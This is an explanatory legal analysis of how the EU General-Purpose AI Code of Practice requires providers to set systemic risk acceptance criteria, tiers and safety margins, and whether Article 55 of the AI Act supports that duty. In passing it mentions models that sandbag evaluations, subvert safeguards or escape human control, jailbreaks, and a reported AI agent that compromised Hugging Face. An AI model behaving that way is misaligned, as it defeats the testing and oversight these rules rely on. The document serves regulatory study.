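# Systemic risk acceptance criteria in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: legal basis, drafting and legal force

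## The EU's rules for the most capable AI models and the Code that accompanies them

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a 2024 regulation that governs AI products on the EU market. Much of it concerns AI systems, which are finished applications such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many of those applications run. In that chapter, Article 55 places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable models, because lawmakers thought those models could cause very large-scale harm.

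One of the duties, set out in Article 55, is to "assess and mitigate" what the Act calls systemic risks. The Act sets no figure or test for how much risk may remain after mitigation. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document to help companies comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) paraphrases it as requiring signatories to set and justify criteria for an acceptable level of systemic risk, and to go ahead with development and release only when their model meets them. Signatories therefore accept a stopping rule that Article 55 does not state. The main legal question about this requirement is whether the article implies it anyway.

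In ordinary risk management, an acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding whether a risk is low enough to accept, set before the results are known. For example, a passenger lift's cables must hold several times the heaviest permitted load, so an engineer tests them and keeps the lift shut if they fall short. Someone has to choose that multiple, because the test only shows how strong the cables are.

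Technical standards set the acceptable level of risk for lifts, but under the Code each company sets its own. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the main value of setting thresholds in advance is that a company cannot quietly loosen them as a release date approaches. CSET also noted that almost no AI company had defined acceptable risk until then, which gave companies wide discretion when commercial pressure is strongest.

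### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines two categories of AI model, one inside the other. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. Because these qualities are hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines use a proxy. According to the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train it. These operations are single arithmetic steps, and their total is a rough measure of the size of a training run.

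Article 51 provides two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as a model with systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation.

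Under the first route, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. CSET's examples of models above this threshold in July 2025 were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that the rules on general-purpose models would affect.

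The definition refers to the "most advanced" models, which change over time, but the 10^25 threshold is fixed, so a model can stay above it long after better ones have overtaken it. All four of CSET's examples are now well behind the frontier. The Act partly anticipates this problem, as Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission lists the 10^25 figure as under review, and the outcome will determine how many companies have to consider systemic risk.

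### What the law means by systemic risk

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which excludes problems that less capable models would cause just as readily. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", that is, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

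These conditions are still broad. The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content. According to the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. The European Commission has described systemic risk more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day.

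The definition identifies which risks are systemic but does not rank them. Its only word of degree, "significant", applies to whether a risk counts as systemic, not to whether a company may accept it. The definition also covers such varied risks that a threshold suited to help with building a biological weapon would be of little use for judging discriminatory content. The Code narrows the range by specifying four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others.

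Shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that experts saw the incident as an example of two of the four risks: loss of control over advanced systems and the use of models for cyberattacks.

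### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) applies on top of the documentation and copyright duties that Article 53 sets for general-purpose models. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the article from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Its four points are:

- (a) Evaluate the model, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it. The purpose is to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
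- (b) "Assess and mitigate" the systemic risks that the model may pose at EU level, along with whatever gives rise to them, whether they stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- (c) Keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU fundamental-rights obligations.
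- (d) Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Acceptance criteria fall under point (b), the broadest of the four. Point (a) refers to the state of the art, point (c) sets a loose deadline, and point (d) requires an adequate level of protection, but point (b) requires companies to assess and mitigate risks without setting a standard for how well they must do so. On a literal reading, a company could comply by examining a grave risk and reducing it slightly, which few people would call good risk management. CSET describes the Act as relatively vague here and the Code as the means of filling in the detail.

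Point (b) covers risks from development as well as from sale and use, even though the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before market release.

### Why the Act relies on a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap obvious. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems after the Commission had set out the details in an implementing act. The European Parliament wanted the Act to set specific requirements for what it called foundation models, along with a regular dialogue between regulators and developers. Neither institution proposed a code of practice.

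Codes entered the text during the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on the final version. There is no public record of those talks, so the origin of the idea is partly inferred. It appears to go back to a November 2023 "non-paper", an informal position document, from the French, German and Italian governments. They opposed putting "un-tested norms" on foundation models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" at first, possibly followed by European standards.

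The final Act kept something of that odd combination, since the duties in Article 55 are binding law but the code that gives them detail is voluntary. Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and that carries more legal weight. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. The Code was meant as a stopgap, but when the duties took effect the Commission had not requested a standard to replace it.

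Much depends on the Code because lawmakers agreed on general duties under time pressure and left the detail to a later process. The Act only loosely describes who takes part in that process.

### Who wrote the Code, and what is in it

Providers are the companies or other bodies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Only providers carry the duties and can sign the Code. According to Soares, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta has not. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter.

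The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It organised the drafting of the Code, chose the people who wrote it, gave them legal advice and now checks compliance. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in the AI safety team.

The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states and advises on how to apply the Act. It had little influence on the Code, partly because its steering group on general-purpose models was set up only after drafting had begun. Its formal role was to assess, with the AI Office, whether the finished Code was adequate.

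The Code's chairs and vice-chairs, 13 independent experts whom the AI Office appointed but did not pay, ran the working groups, reviewed the written comments and wrote every draft. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations. The chairs did not need these stakeholders to agree, unlike the committees that write European standards, which work by consensus. They could therefore keep a rule that many participants disliked, though the text would have been of little use if no major provider would sign it or the Commission rejected it.

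Most of the chairs came from computer science or AI governance, and the only lawyers among them worked on copyright. People with a background in technical risk management therefore shaped the part of the Code on acceptance criteria, which may explain why it resembles a safety engineer's procedure more than a statute. Under a confidentiality declaration, the chairs cannot disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval, so outsiders can only partly reconstruct their reasons, mainly from the published drafts and the participants' public statements.

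The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to duties in Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest and the only one that concerns Article 55. It applies only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk, and it contains all of the Code's material on acceptance criteria.

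### The main dates

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025: the first, second and third drafts of the Code appear.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission publishes the final Code, more than two months after the statutory deadline of 2 May.
- 2 August 2025: the duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply.
- 27 July 2026: an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force.
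- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin, including fines.
- 2 August 2027: models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

For new models, the duties applied from August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, although Reuters reported in July 2025 that companies had until the later date to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) confirms that providers had to assess and mitigate systemic risks during the intervening year, while the AI Office held technical discussions with them. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand information or access to a model, require mitigation measures, have a model withdrawn from the market, and issue fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, though it still regards discussion as its first tool.

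The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amendment of July 2026, rewrote Article 56(6), which governs how the Commission assesses a code of practice and what official standing the code can acquire. It did not change the four duties in Article 55(1).

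## What the Code asks providers to define and decide

Commitment 4 in the Safety and Security Chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the stopping rule, which draws on several other parts of the chapter. A signatory writes its acceptance criteria into its Framework, a company-level document on how it manages systemic risk. It then applies the criteria to each model, decides whether to go ahead, and explains the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report.

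The criteria also determine how strong a signatory's safeguards must be, because Commitments 5 and 6, on safety and security mitigations, require signatories to do enough to make the risks acceptable under Commitment 4. A signatory that writes lenient criteria therefore lowers the standard for its own safeguards.

### What the Framework must contain

Under Measure 1.1, a Framework must cover four points about acceptance:

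- the acceptance criteria, including the systemic risk tiers, with a justification and an account of how the company uses them;
- a high-level description of the safeguards the company would need once a model reaches each tier;
- an estimate of when the company expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached so far;
- whether outside parties, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, and if so how.

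The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions. The AI Office can use it to see roughly how soon a company will need safeguards that it may not have built yet. The company only has to disclose whether it consults outside parties, so one that consults nobody complies by saying so.

The company must confirm its Framework, meaning that its own governance bodies have approved it, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk and no later than two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. At least once a year after release, it must check whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it.

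### Which risks need criteria

Signatories need acceptance criteria for every systemic risk they identify, and Appendix 1.4 of the Code specifies four of these risks in advance. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is that a model helps people carry out attacks or cause accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier to obtain. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

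Beyond these four, each company must look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks of the kinds named in the Act's definition. The Code's examples include privacy, discrimination, economic security and concentration of power. The company then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

That decision matters a good deal for fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk (2025)* notes that the specified list barely mentions them, apart from a limited reference under harmful manipulation. A company must therefore have a criterion for cyber offence whatever its own search finds, but it needs one for discrimination only if it concludes from that search that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model.

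### Tiers and other criteria

For each of the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define "appropriate" systemic risk tiers. The tiers must meet three conditions.

- **Capability.** Tiers must rest on what the model can do. A company may add other measures, such as the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or estimates of risk.
- **Measurability.** Some test or other form of measurement has to be able to show whether a model has reached the tier.
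- **Headroom.** At least one tier must lie beyond the model. If a model reaches the top tier, the company has to define a higher one.

The cyber tier in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the second condition. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the framework is a template. The tier begins when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe this definition or the safeguards attached to it.

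For other systemic risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This exception makes sense for harms that are difficult to measure. According to the survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), discrimination and human-rights harms are hard to estimate clearly, even qualitatively.

The same survey lists loss of control as hard to measure because no relevant historical data exist. But it is a specified risk, so companies cannot use the exception and must find something measurable. METR's template uses substitutes, such as whether a model can complete realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more. For harmful manipulation, the August 2025 version of the template leaves the tier blank for the company to fill in, which suggests that nobody had an obvious candidate.

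Capability is also only part of risk. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can do so in words ("moderate"), as a matrix ("probability: unlikely" against "impact: high"), or in percentages and euros. A company must consider these estimates in its acceptance determination, along with everything else it learned in identifying and analysing the risk, but the Code gives no rule for how much they should count. A company could sort its models mainly by test score and give the estimates little weight. This would be a weak approach because, as METR notes, benchmark scores do not map clearly to capacity for real-world harm. Companies have nonetheless settled on capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes as current best practice among frontier developers.

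Measure 1.1 ties each tier to a set of mitigations, so reaching a tier mainly determines which safeguards a model needs and does not automatically make its risk unacceptable. A less capable model can therefore fail where a more capable one passes, if only the more capable one has the safeguards for its tier. AIGI (2025), an AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford, similarly describes tiers in general as definite thresholds that trigger stronger precautions. A company may still define a tier at which it would not release a model, whatever the safeguards, but the Code does not require it to.

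Companies also have to test their safeguards. The more a company's acceptance determination relies on a particular safeguard, the broader and deeper its tests of that safeguard must be. The tests must include deliberate attempts to break it, such as jailbreaking, where users word requests to get around a model's refusals. *Code of Practice* (2025), an online reader made by Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs, reproduces this requirement in Appendix 3.

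Measure 4.1 requires a company to define its systemic risk acceptance criteria, describe how it will use them to decide whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable, and justify how using them "ensures" that those risks are acceptable. "Ensures" is a demanding standard, and a company that only lists its tiers has not met the requirement.

### The safety margin

A test result is an estimate, and it can easily be too low. Measure 4.1 therefore requires signatories to build a safety margin into the acceptance determination. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and must account for three sources of uncertainty:

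- **The source of the risk may change.** A model can become more capable after the assessment, for example through further training or access to new tools.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** Testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do, which the Code calls under-elicitation. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- **The mitigations may fail.** Users may circumvent a safeguard or switch it off, or the model itself may subvert it.

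Weak testing and later improvements to a model affect which tier it belongs in, while the chance that safeguards fail affects whether the protection for that tier is enough. A margin that only adds points to a test score would therefore not account for safeguard failure.

Appendix 3 sets testing standards meant to limit the first of these problems. Evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Companies must normally use independent external evaluators too. If a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without them, but must count the missing outside check as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks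 are acceptable.

The Code does not fix the size of the margin or its unit. A provider could express it in percentage points on a test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes another option that developers already used. They set a buffer in months, or in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts gains in efficiency. They then look for test results showing that a model is still at least that far from the dangerous capability. Nobody can run evaluations constantly, so a company needs to know that a model will not reach that capability before the next round.

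### Proceeding, holding back and assessing again

Measure 4.2 turns the verdict into a decision. A signatory may proceed with developing a model, placing it on the market or using it only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it must put that right before it proceeds. It has to do the following:

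- hold the model back, restrict its availability (for example through licence terms), withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
- add safety or security mitigations;
- go through identification, analysis and acceptance determination again.

The loop repeats until the company can reach a positive verdict. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)*, a legal analysis, interprets the measure as a duty to restrict or refrain from deployment and to repeat the assessment once new safeguards are in place. The words "as necessary" leave the company some choice between these steps. If a filter is weak, for example, a company might limit access to the model while it repairs the filter. Recall would make sense only if that was not enough.

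The Code is less clear about how the rule works during development. Measure 4.2 covers development, but the steps it lists mostly concern the market, and the chapter requires a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". During training, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a given amount of computation, and the results may show that a full assessment is necessary.

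In November 2025 METR revised its template and quoted the Commission's guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and assessment must continue throughout the lifecycle. In METR's example, a company should also have strong protection against theft before it trains a model that will reach the cyber tier, since limits on release do little to stop someone who has stolen the model.

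Under Appendix 2, a company can skip the independent external evaluation and some of the reporting for a model that is no riskier than an existing "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that has completed the full process or one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. In the second case, acceptance criteria may never have been applied to the reference model. The appendix requires only that the company knows the reference model well and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The company must still determine whether the new model's risks are acceptable.

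### The justification in the Model Report

A company's Framework explains how it will judge its models in general, while its Model Report explains what it concluded about a particular model. Under Measure 7.2, the company must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including details of its safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, how it decided to proceed, and whether external evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

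If one of the conditions in the report occurs, the company has grounds to update it and repeat the full assessment. A serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a better testing method can also give it grounds to do so. If the company plans a change that would trigger an update, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

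Measure 7.3 requires the company to support its conclusion with all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risk, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. This comparison lets the AI Office see how much of the company's case depends on safeguards and how much on the limits of the model.

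A company must give the Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay, including its justification for accepting the risk.

### A worked example for cyber offence

The company, tiers and figures in this example are invented. The company measures cyber capability with a set of offensive security tasks and writes the following tiers into its Framework. The Tier 2 safeguards resemble those in METR's template.

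| Tier | Share of test tasks solved | Safeguards the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Below 50% | Training to refuse harmful requests; basic monitoring |
| Tier 2 | 50% to below 80% | Identity checks for advanced cyber functions; filters on inputs and outputs; automated and human monitoring; strong protection against theft |
| Tier 3 | 80% and above | Access only for vetted security organisations |

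The new model solves 38% of the tasks. On an earlier model, outside testers got a score 10 points higher than the company's own team, so the company adds 10 points for weak testing. It adds 5 more because it expects better tools to improve the model after release:

38 + 10 + 5 = 53

The adjusted score of 53% puts the model in Tier 2, although the raw score is 12 points below the Tier 2 threshold. The company therefore has to apply the Tier 2 safeguards. If they are in place and work, it can find the cyber risk acceptable. It can then proceed, as long as the model's other risks and the overall risk are also acceptable.

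Suppose, however, that testers find a wording that reliably gets past the filter. The model is still in Tier 2, but its protection is weaker than the tier requires, so the company must not release it as planned. The company could repair the filter, or limit the cyber functions to a small group of customers, and then assess the model again. Uncertainty about mitigations matters at this step, and adding points to the score would not have dealt with it.

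In the Model Report, the company would explain the two allowances and the tests of its filter, and name the conditions under which its case would no longer hold. One might be a new tool that lifts the raw score to 65%, because adding the same 15 points would bring the model to 80% and into Tier 3. The company would then also need to define a Tier 4, so that one tier remained unreached.

The Code does not prescribe this arithmetic. A company could instead use a buffer in months, a range of scores, or a reasoned judgement by experts. The size of the margin can change which safeguards are needed. If the company in the example had allowed 6 points for weak testing instead of 10, the total would have been 49% and the Tier 1 safeguards would have been enough. Measure 4.1 limits the choice between 6 and 10 only by requiring that the margin be appropriate and that the company explain it.

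### What the text leaves open

The Code does not state how much harm is acceptable, in deaths, euros or probabilities. Measure 3.4 comes closest, with an example matrix that sets "X-Y%" against "X-Y EUR damage", but the values are placeholders. The glossary does not define "acceptable" either. It describes acceptance criteria as the criteria a company uses to decide whether its risks are acceptable, so the definition relies on the company's own judgement. Whether the Act limits that judgement is a separate legal question.

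The test for tiers is also loose. A company could set its only cyber tier at completing 95% of the test tasks. That tier would meet all three formal conditions, because it would be based on capability, it would be measurable, and almost no model would have reached it. The only objection would be that the tier is not "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could base a challenge on that definition, but the definition does not specify where a company should set the tier.

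The hardest gap to fill is probably how to judge the overall risk. Signatories must find each risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable, but the Code provides no method for combining the individual risks. If a company accepted a 1% yearly chance of disaster from each of four independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3.9% a year. That calculation needs probabilities, which capability tiers do not supply, so a provider cannot add Tier 2 for cyber offence to Tier 1 for manipulation. The risks may also interact, for instance if a model that escapes its operators' control is also good at hacking.

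METR confirms that the Code requires a process for judging aggregate risk but doesn't prescribe one, and lists a few options. Providers could set an overall limit, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They could also list severe outcomes to avoid, or use a score that multiplies likelihood by impact. These methods could lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds a similar gap in the earlier step of estimating risk, where the Code offers examples of estimates but no specific guidance on presenting them in a way that shows their uncertainty.

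The chairs and vice-chairs expected the text to need further work. In a statement issued with the final Code, they asked the Commission to review the Safety and Security chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to add guidance in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, includes the statement in its online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

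Signatories can work out common answers in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the taskforce's purpose as coherent application of the Code. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the taskforce discussed in July 2026 how information on the real-world use of models could support systemic risk assessments.

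### The checks on a company's choices

The Code makes it harder in several ways for a company to set very low criteria. First, the company must put the criteria in writing before release. The four-week deadline usually falls during or soon after training, when the company may not yet know how the finished model will perform, so it is less able to fit the tiers to the results.

The limit is weaker than it looks, because a company can update its Framework later and Measure 1.3 does not forbid raising a tier shortly before a release. The company would have to record the change in a changelog, explain how and why it made the change, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. These rules only ensure that the AI Office learns of the change and the reasons for it, so CSET goes too far when it argues that criteria defined in advance keep providers from adjusting their tolerance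 flexibly ahead of a deployment decision.

The duty to justify the criteria does more to limit their content. A company with a single tier at 95% would have to explain in its Framework how that tier ensures an acceptable risk from a model that solves 90% of the tasks. It would then have to justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable in the Model Report, alongside the test results. Measure 10.1 also requires it to keep track of its key decisions so it can show them to the AI Office on request.

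Notification gives the Office these documents, so it can compare one company's tiers with another's. But the Code does not require companies to wait for the Office's approval before releasing a model. A new signatory should send its Framework at least about a week before its first release, but it may send the Model Report on the day of release. The Office will therefore often have to examine a company's reasons after the model is in use.

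Signatories also commit to a Framework that is "state-of-the-art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice (the methods that providers accept as the best available). A company therefore cannot defend weak criteria merely by pointing out that its competitors use them too. If one company or research group develops a clearly better way to set tiers, the others should have to match it.

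This requirement concerns methods more than outcomes, and a company could use the most advanced method available to justify a high level of risk. Following the Code's headings is not enough either. METR's November 2025 template covers the required contents of a Framework, but METR says it does not believe the template is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

Outsiders have a much smaller role than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. A researcher who suspects that a company has set its tiers too high may see only a summary, without the full justification or the size of the safety margin.

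## Whether Article 55 supports a duty to set acceptance criteria

Signing the Code is optional, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. If the article requires providers to decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, a company that has not signed, such as Meta, needs acceptance criteria too, and the Commission could fine it for having none. If it does not, signatories have promised more than the law requires, as some companies say.

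A provider might have to do up to three things: judge whether the remaining risk is low enough, set the criteria for that judgement before seeing the test results, and withhold a model that does not meet them. Article 55 could require the judgement without requiring the other two, and the legal support for each is different.

Article 55(1)(b) can reasonably be read in more than one way, and no court is known to have ruled on whether it supports a duty to set acceptance criteria. The lack of rulings is unsurprising, since enforcement began only in August 2026. The academic literature is also recent. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models, beginning with the chapter that contains Articles 55 and 56. The commentary's general editor, Christoph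 Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

### Why a duty to mitigate needs a stopping point

The basic argument for a legal duty starts from the word "mitigate", because mitigation is a matter of degree. A company can keep adding safeguards against cyberattacks, from refusal training to vetting every customer, and without a stated limit it cannot tell when it has done enough.

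Article 55 is most sensibly read as requiring more than a minimal reduction in systemic risk but less than its complete removal. If any reduction were enough, the duty would be nearly empty, and the Court of Justice usually avoids readings that leave a provision with little practical effect. No company could remove the risk completely, and the Act plainly assumes that models with systemic risk will be on the market. A provider that claims to have met its duty must therefore have some idea of how much risk may remain, and an acceptance criterion is a way to make that idea explicit.

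*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) confirms the gap, finding that no major framework for regulating AI defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets such a threshold. But lawmakers evidently pass AI laws without settling these questions, so the gap alone doesn't prove that they meant each provider to fill it with its own criteria.

The argument also assumes that the stopping point has to be a level of risk, when it could be a level of effort. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's "acceptable residual risk" with older principles of safety regulation, including ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under ALARP, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next step would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose that one filter costs €2 million a year and prevents an expected €20 million of harm, while another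 costs €30 million and prevents an expected €100,000 of harm. The company has to install the first filter but not the second, and it can stop there without deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

If "mitigate" in Article 55 only requires a company to take every practicable precaution, the article requires no acceptance criteria. That is a reasonable reading for moderate risks, but it gives a strange result for the gravest ones. A company whose model still helped people build biological weapons would have complied if it had taken those precautions. British safety regulators, who developed ALARP, avoid this result by adding an upper limit, above which an activity is normally not allowed even if the operator has done all it reasonably can. Since lawmakers wrote Article 55 with very large-scale harm in mind, a reading with some upper limit seems better than one based on effort alone.

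### What the rest of the Act adds

Three other provisions help to fill out the meaning of Article 55, though none mentions acceptance criteria.

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an annotated copy of the Act, inserts this definition wherever the word "risk" appears, a useful reminder that it applies throughout. A provider assessing a systemic risk therefore has to consider how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, not just what the model can do.

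The definition provides a scale for risk but does not set an acceptable level. A 1% yearly chance of €1 billion in damage and a 0.01% chance of €100 billion both come to an expected €10 million a year, and Article 3(2) does not settle whether either is tolerable, or whether they are equally bad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no provider expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. If Article 55 requires criteria that follow the Act's definition of risk, the frameworks that companies had published by then would have fallen short.

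Article 56(2)(d) gives more support. Under the amended text in *Article 56*, codes of practice should cover the measures and procedures for the "assessment and management" of systemic risks, including how companies document them. The measures and procedures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of how severe and probable the risks are and how they can emerge along the value chain.

"Management" is broader than Article 55's "mitigate", because it normally includes deciding whether to reduce, avoid or accept a risk. "Assessment" may be even stronger support for a duty to set criteria. In the vocabulary of ISO, the international standards body, risk assessment ends with an evaluation step, in which an organisation compares the risk with its criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* draws on that vocabulary when it describes organisations as setting the criteria "beforehand".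 On this usage, a provider that has only measured a risk has not finished assessing it. This is probably the best textual argument that providers need criteria, and need them in advance.

This argument has two problems. The Act does not define "assess" or refer to ISO's vocabulary here, and EU courts tend to give terms in EU law an independent meaning. Article 56(2) lists what the AI Office and the AI Board should aim to include in a code, so it places no duty on providers.

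The structure of Article 56 partly answers the second problem. Codes must cover "at least the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55", and the management of systemic risk is listed among the issues this includes. Lawmakers therefore seem to have regarded procedures for managing risk as part of what Article 55 requires. Paragraph 9 supports this reading. If a code had failed, the Commission could have adopted common rules to implement Articles 53 and 55, "including the issues set out in paragraph 2".

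Similarly, under Recital 114 in the AI Act's preamble, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", for example through risk-management policies, accountability and governance processes, and monitoring after release. A risk-management policy with no rule for telling acceptable from unacceptable risks would be a poor one, but the recital offers such policies only as an example. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites a 1989 judgment, *Casa Fleischhandels*, in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may cast light on how to interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be such a rule.

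Together, these provisions make it hard to argue that a provider can comply without any reasoned view of when a systemic risk is low enough. They offer much less support for the form the Code gives that view. The Code introduced capability tiers, safety margins and the Framework, and a provider could reach a reasoned view without them.

### The contrast with high-risk AI systems

Lawmakers included an express acceptance requirement elsewhere in the Act, in Article 9, which covers high-risk AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider's measures must be such that the residual risk "associated with each hazard", and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under paragraph 8, the provider must also test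 the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". According to VDE, a German association for electrical and information technology, the provider may not place the system on the market if the overall residual risk is not acceptable.

| | Article 9 (high-risk AI systems) | Article 55(1) (models with systemic risk) | The Code, Measures 4.1 and 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider judges | Residual risk of "each hazard", and overall | Systemic risks at EU level | "Each identified" systemic risk, and overall |
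| Standard | Acceptable | None stated | Acceptable |
| Set in advance | Metrics and probabilistic thresholds for testing | Not mentioned | Tiers and other criteria |
| If the risk is too high | The system stays off the market | Not mentioned | The company does not proceed until it has put this right |

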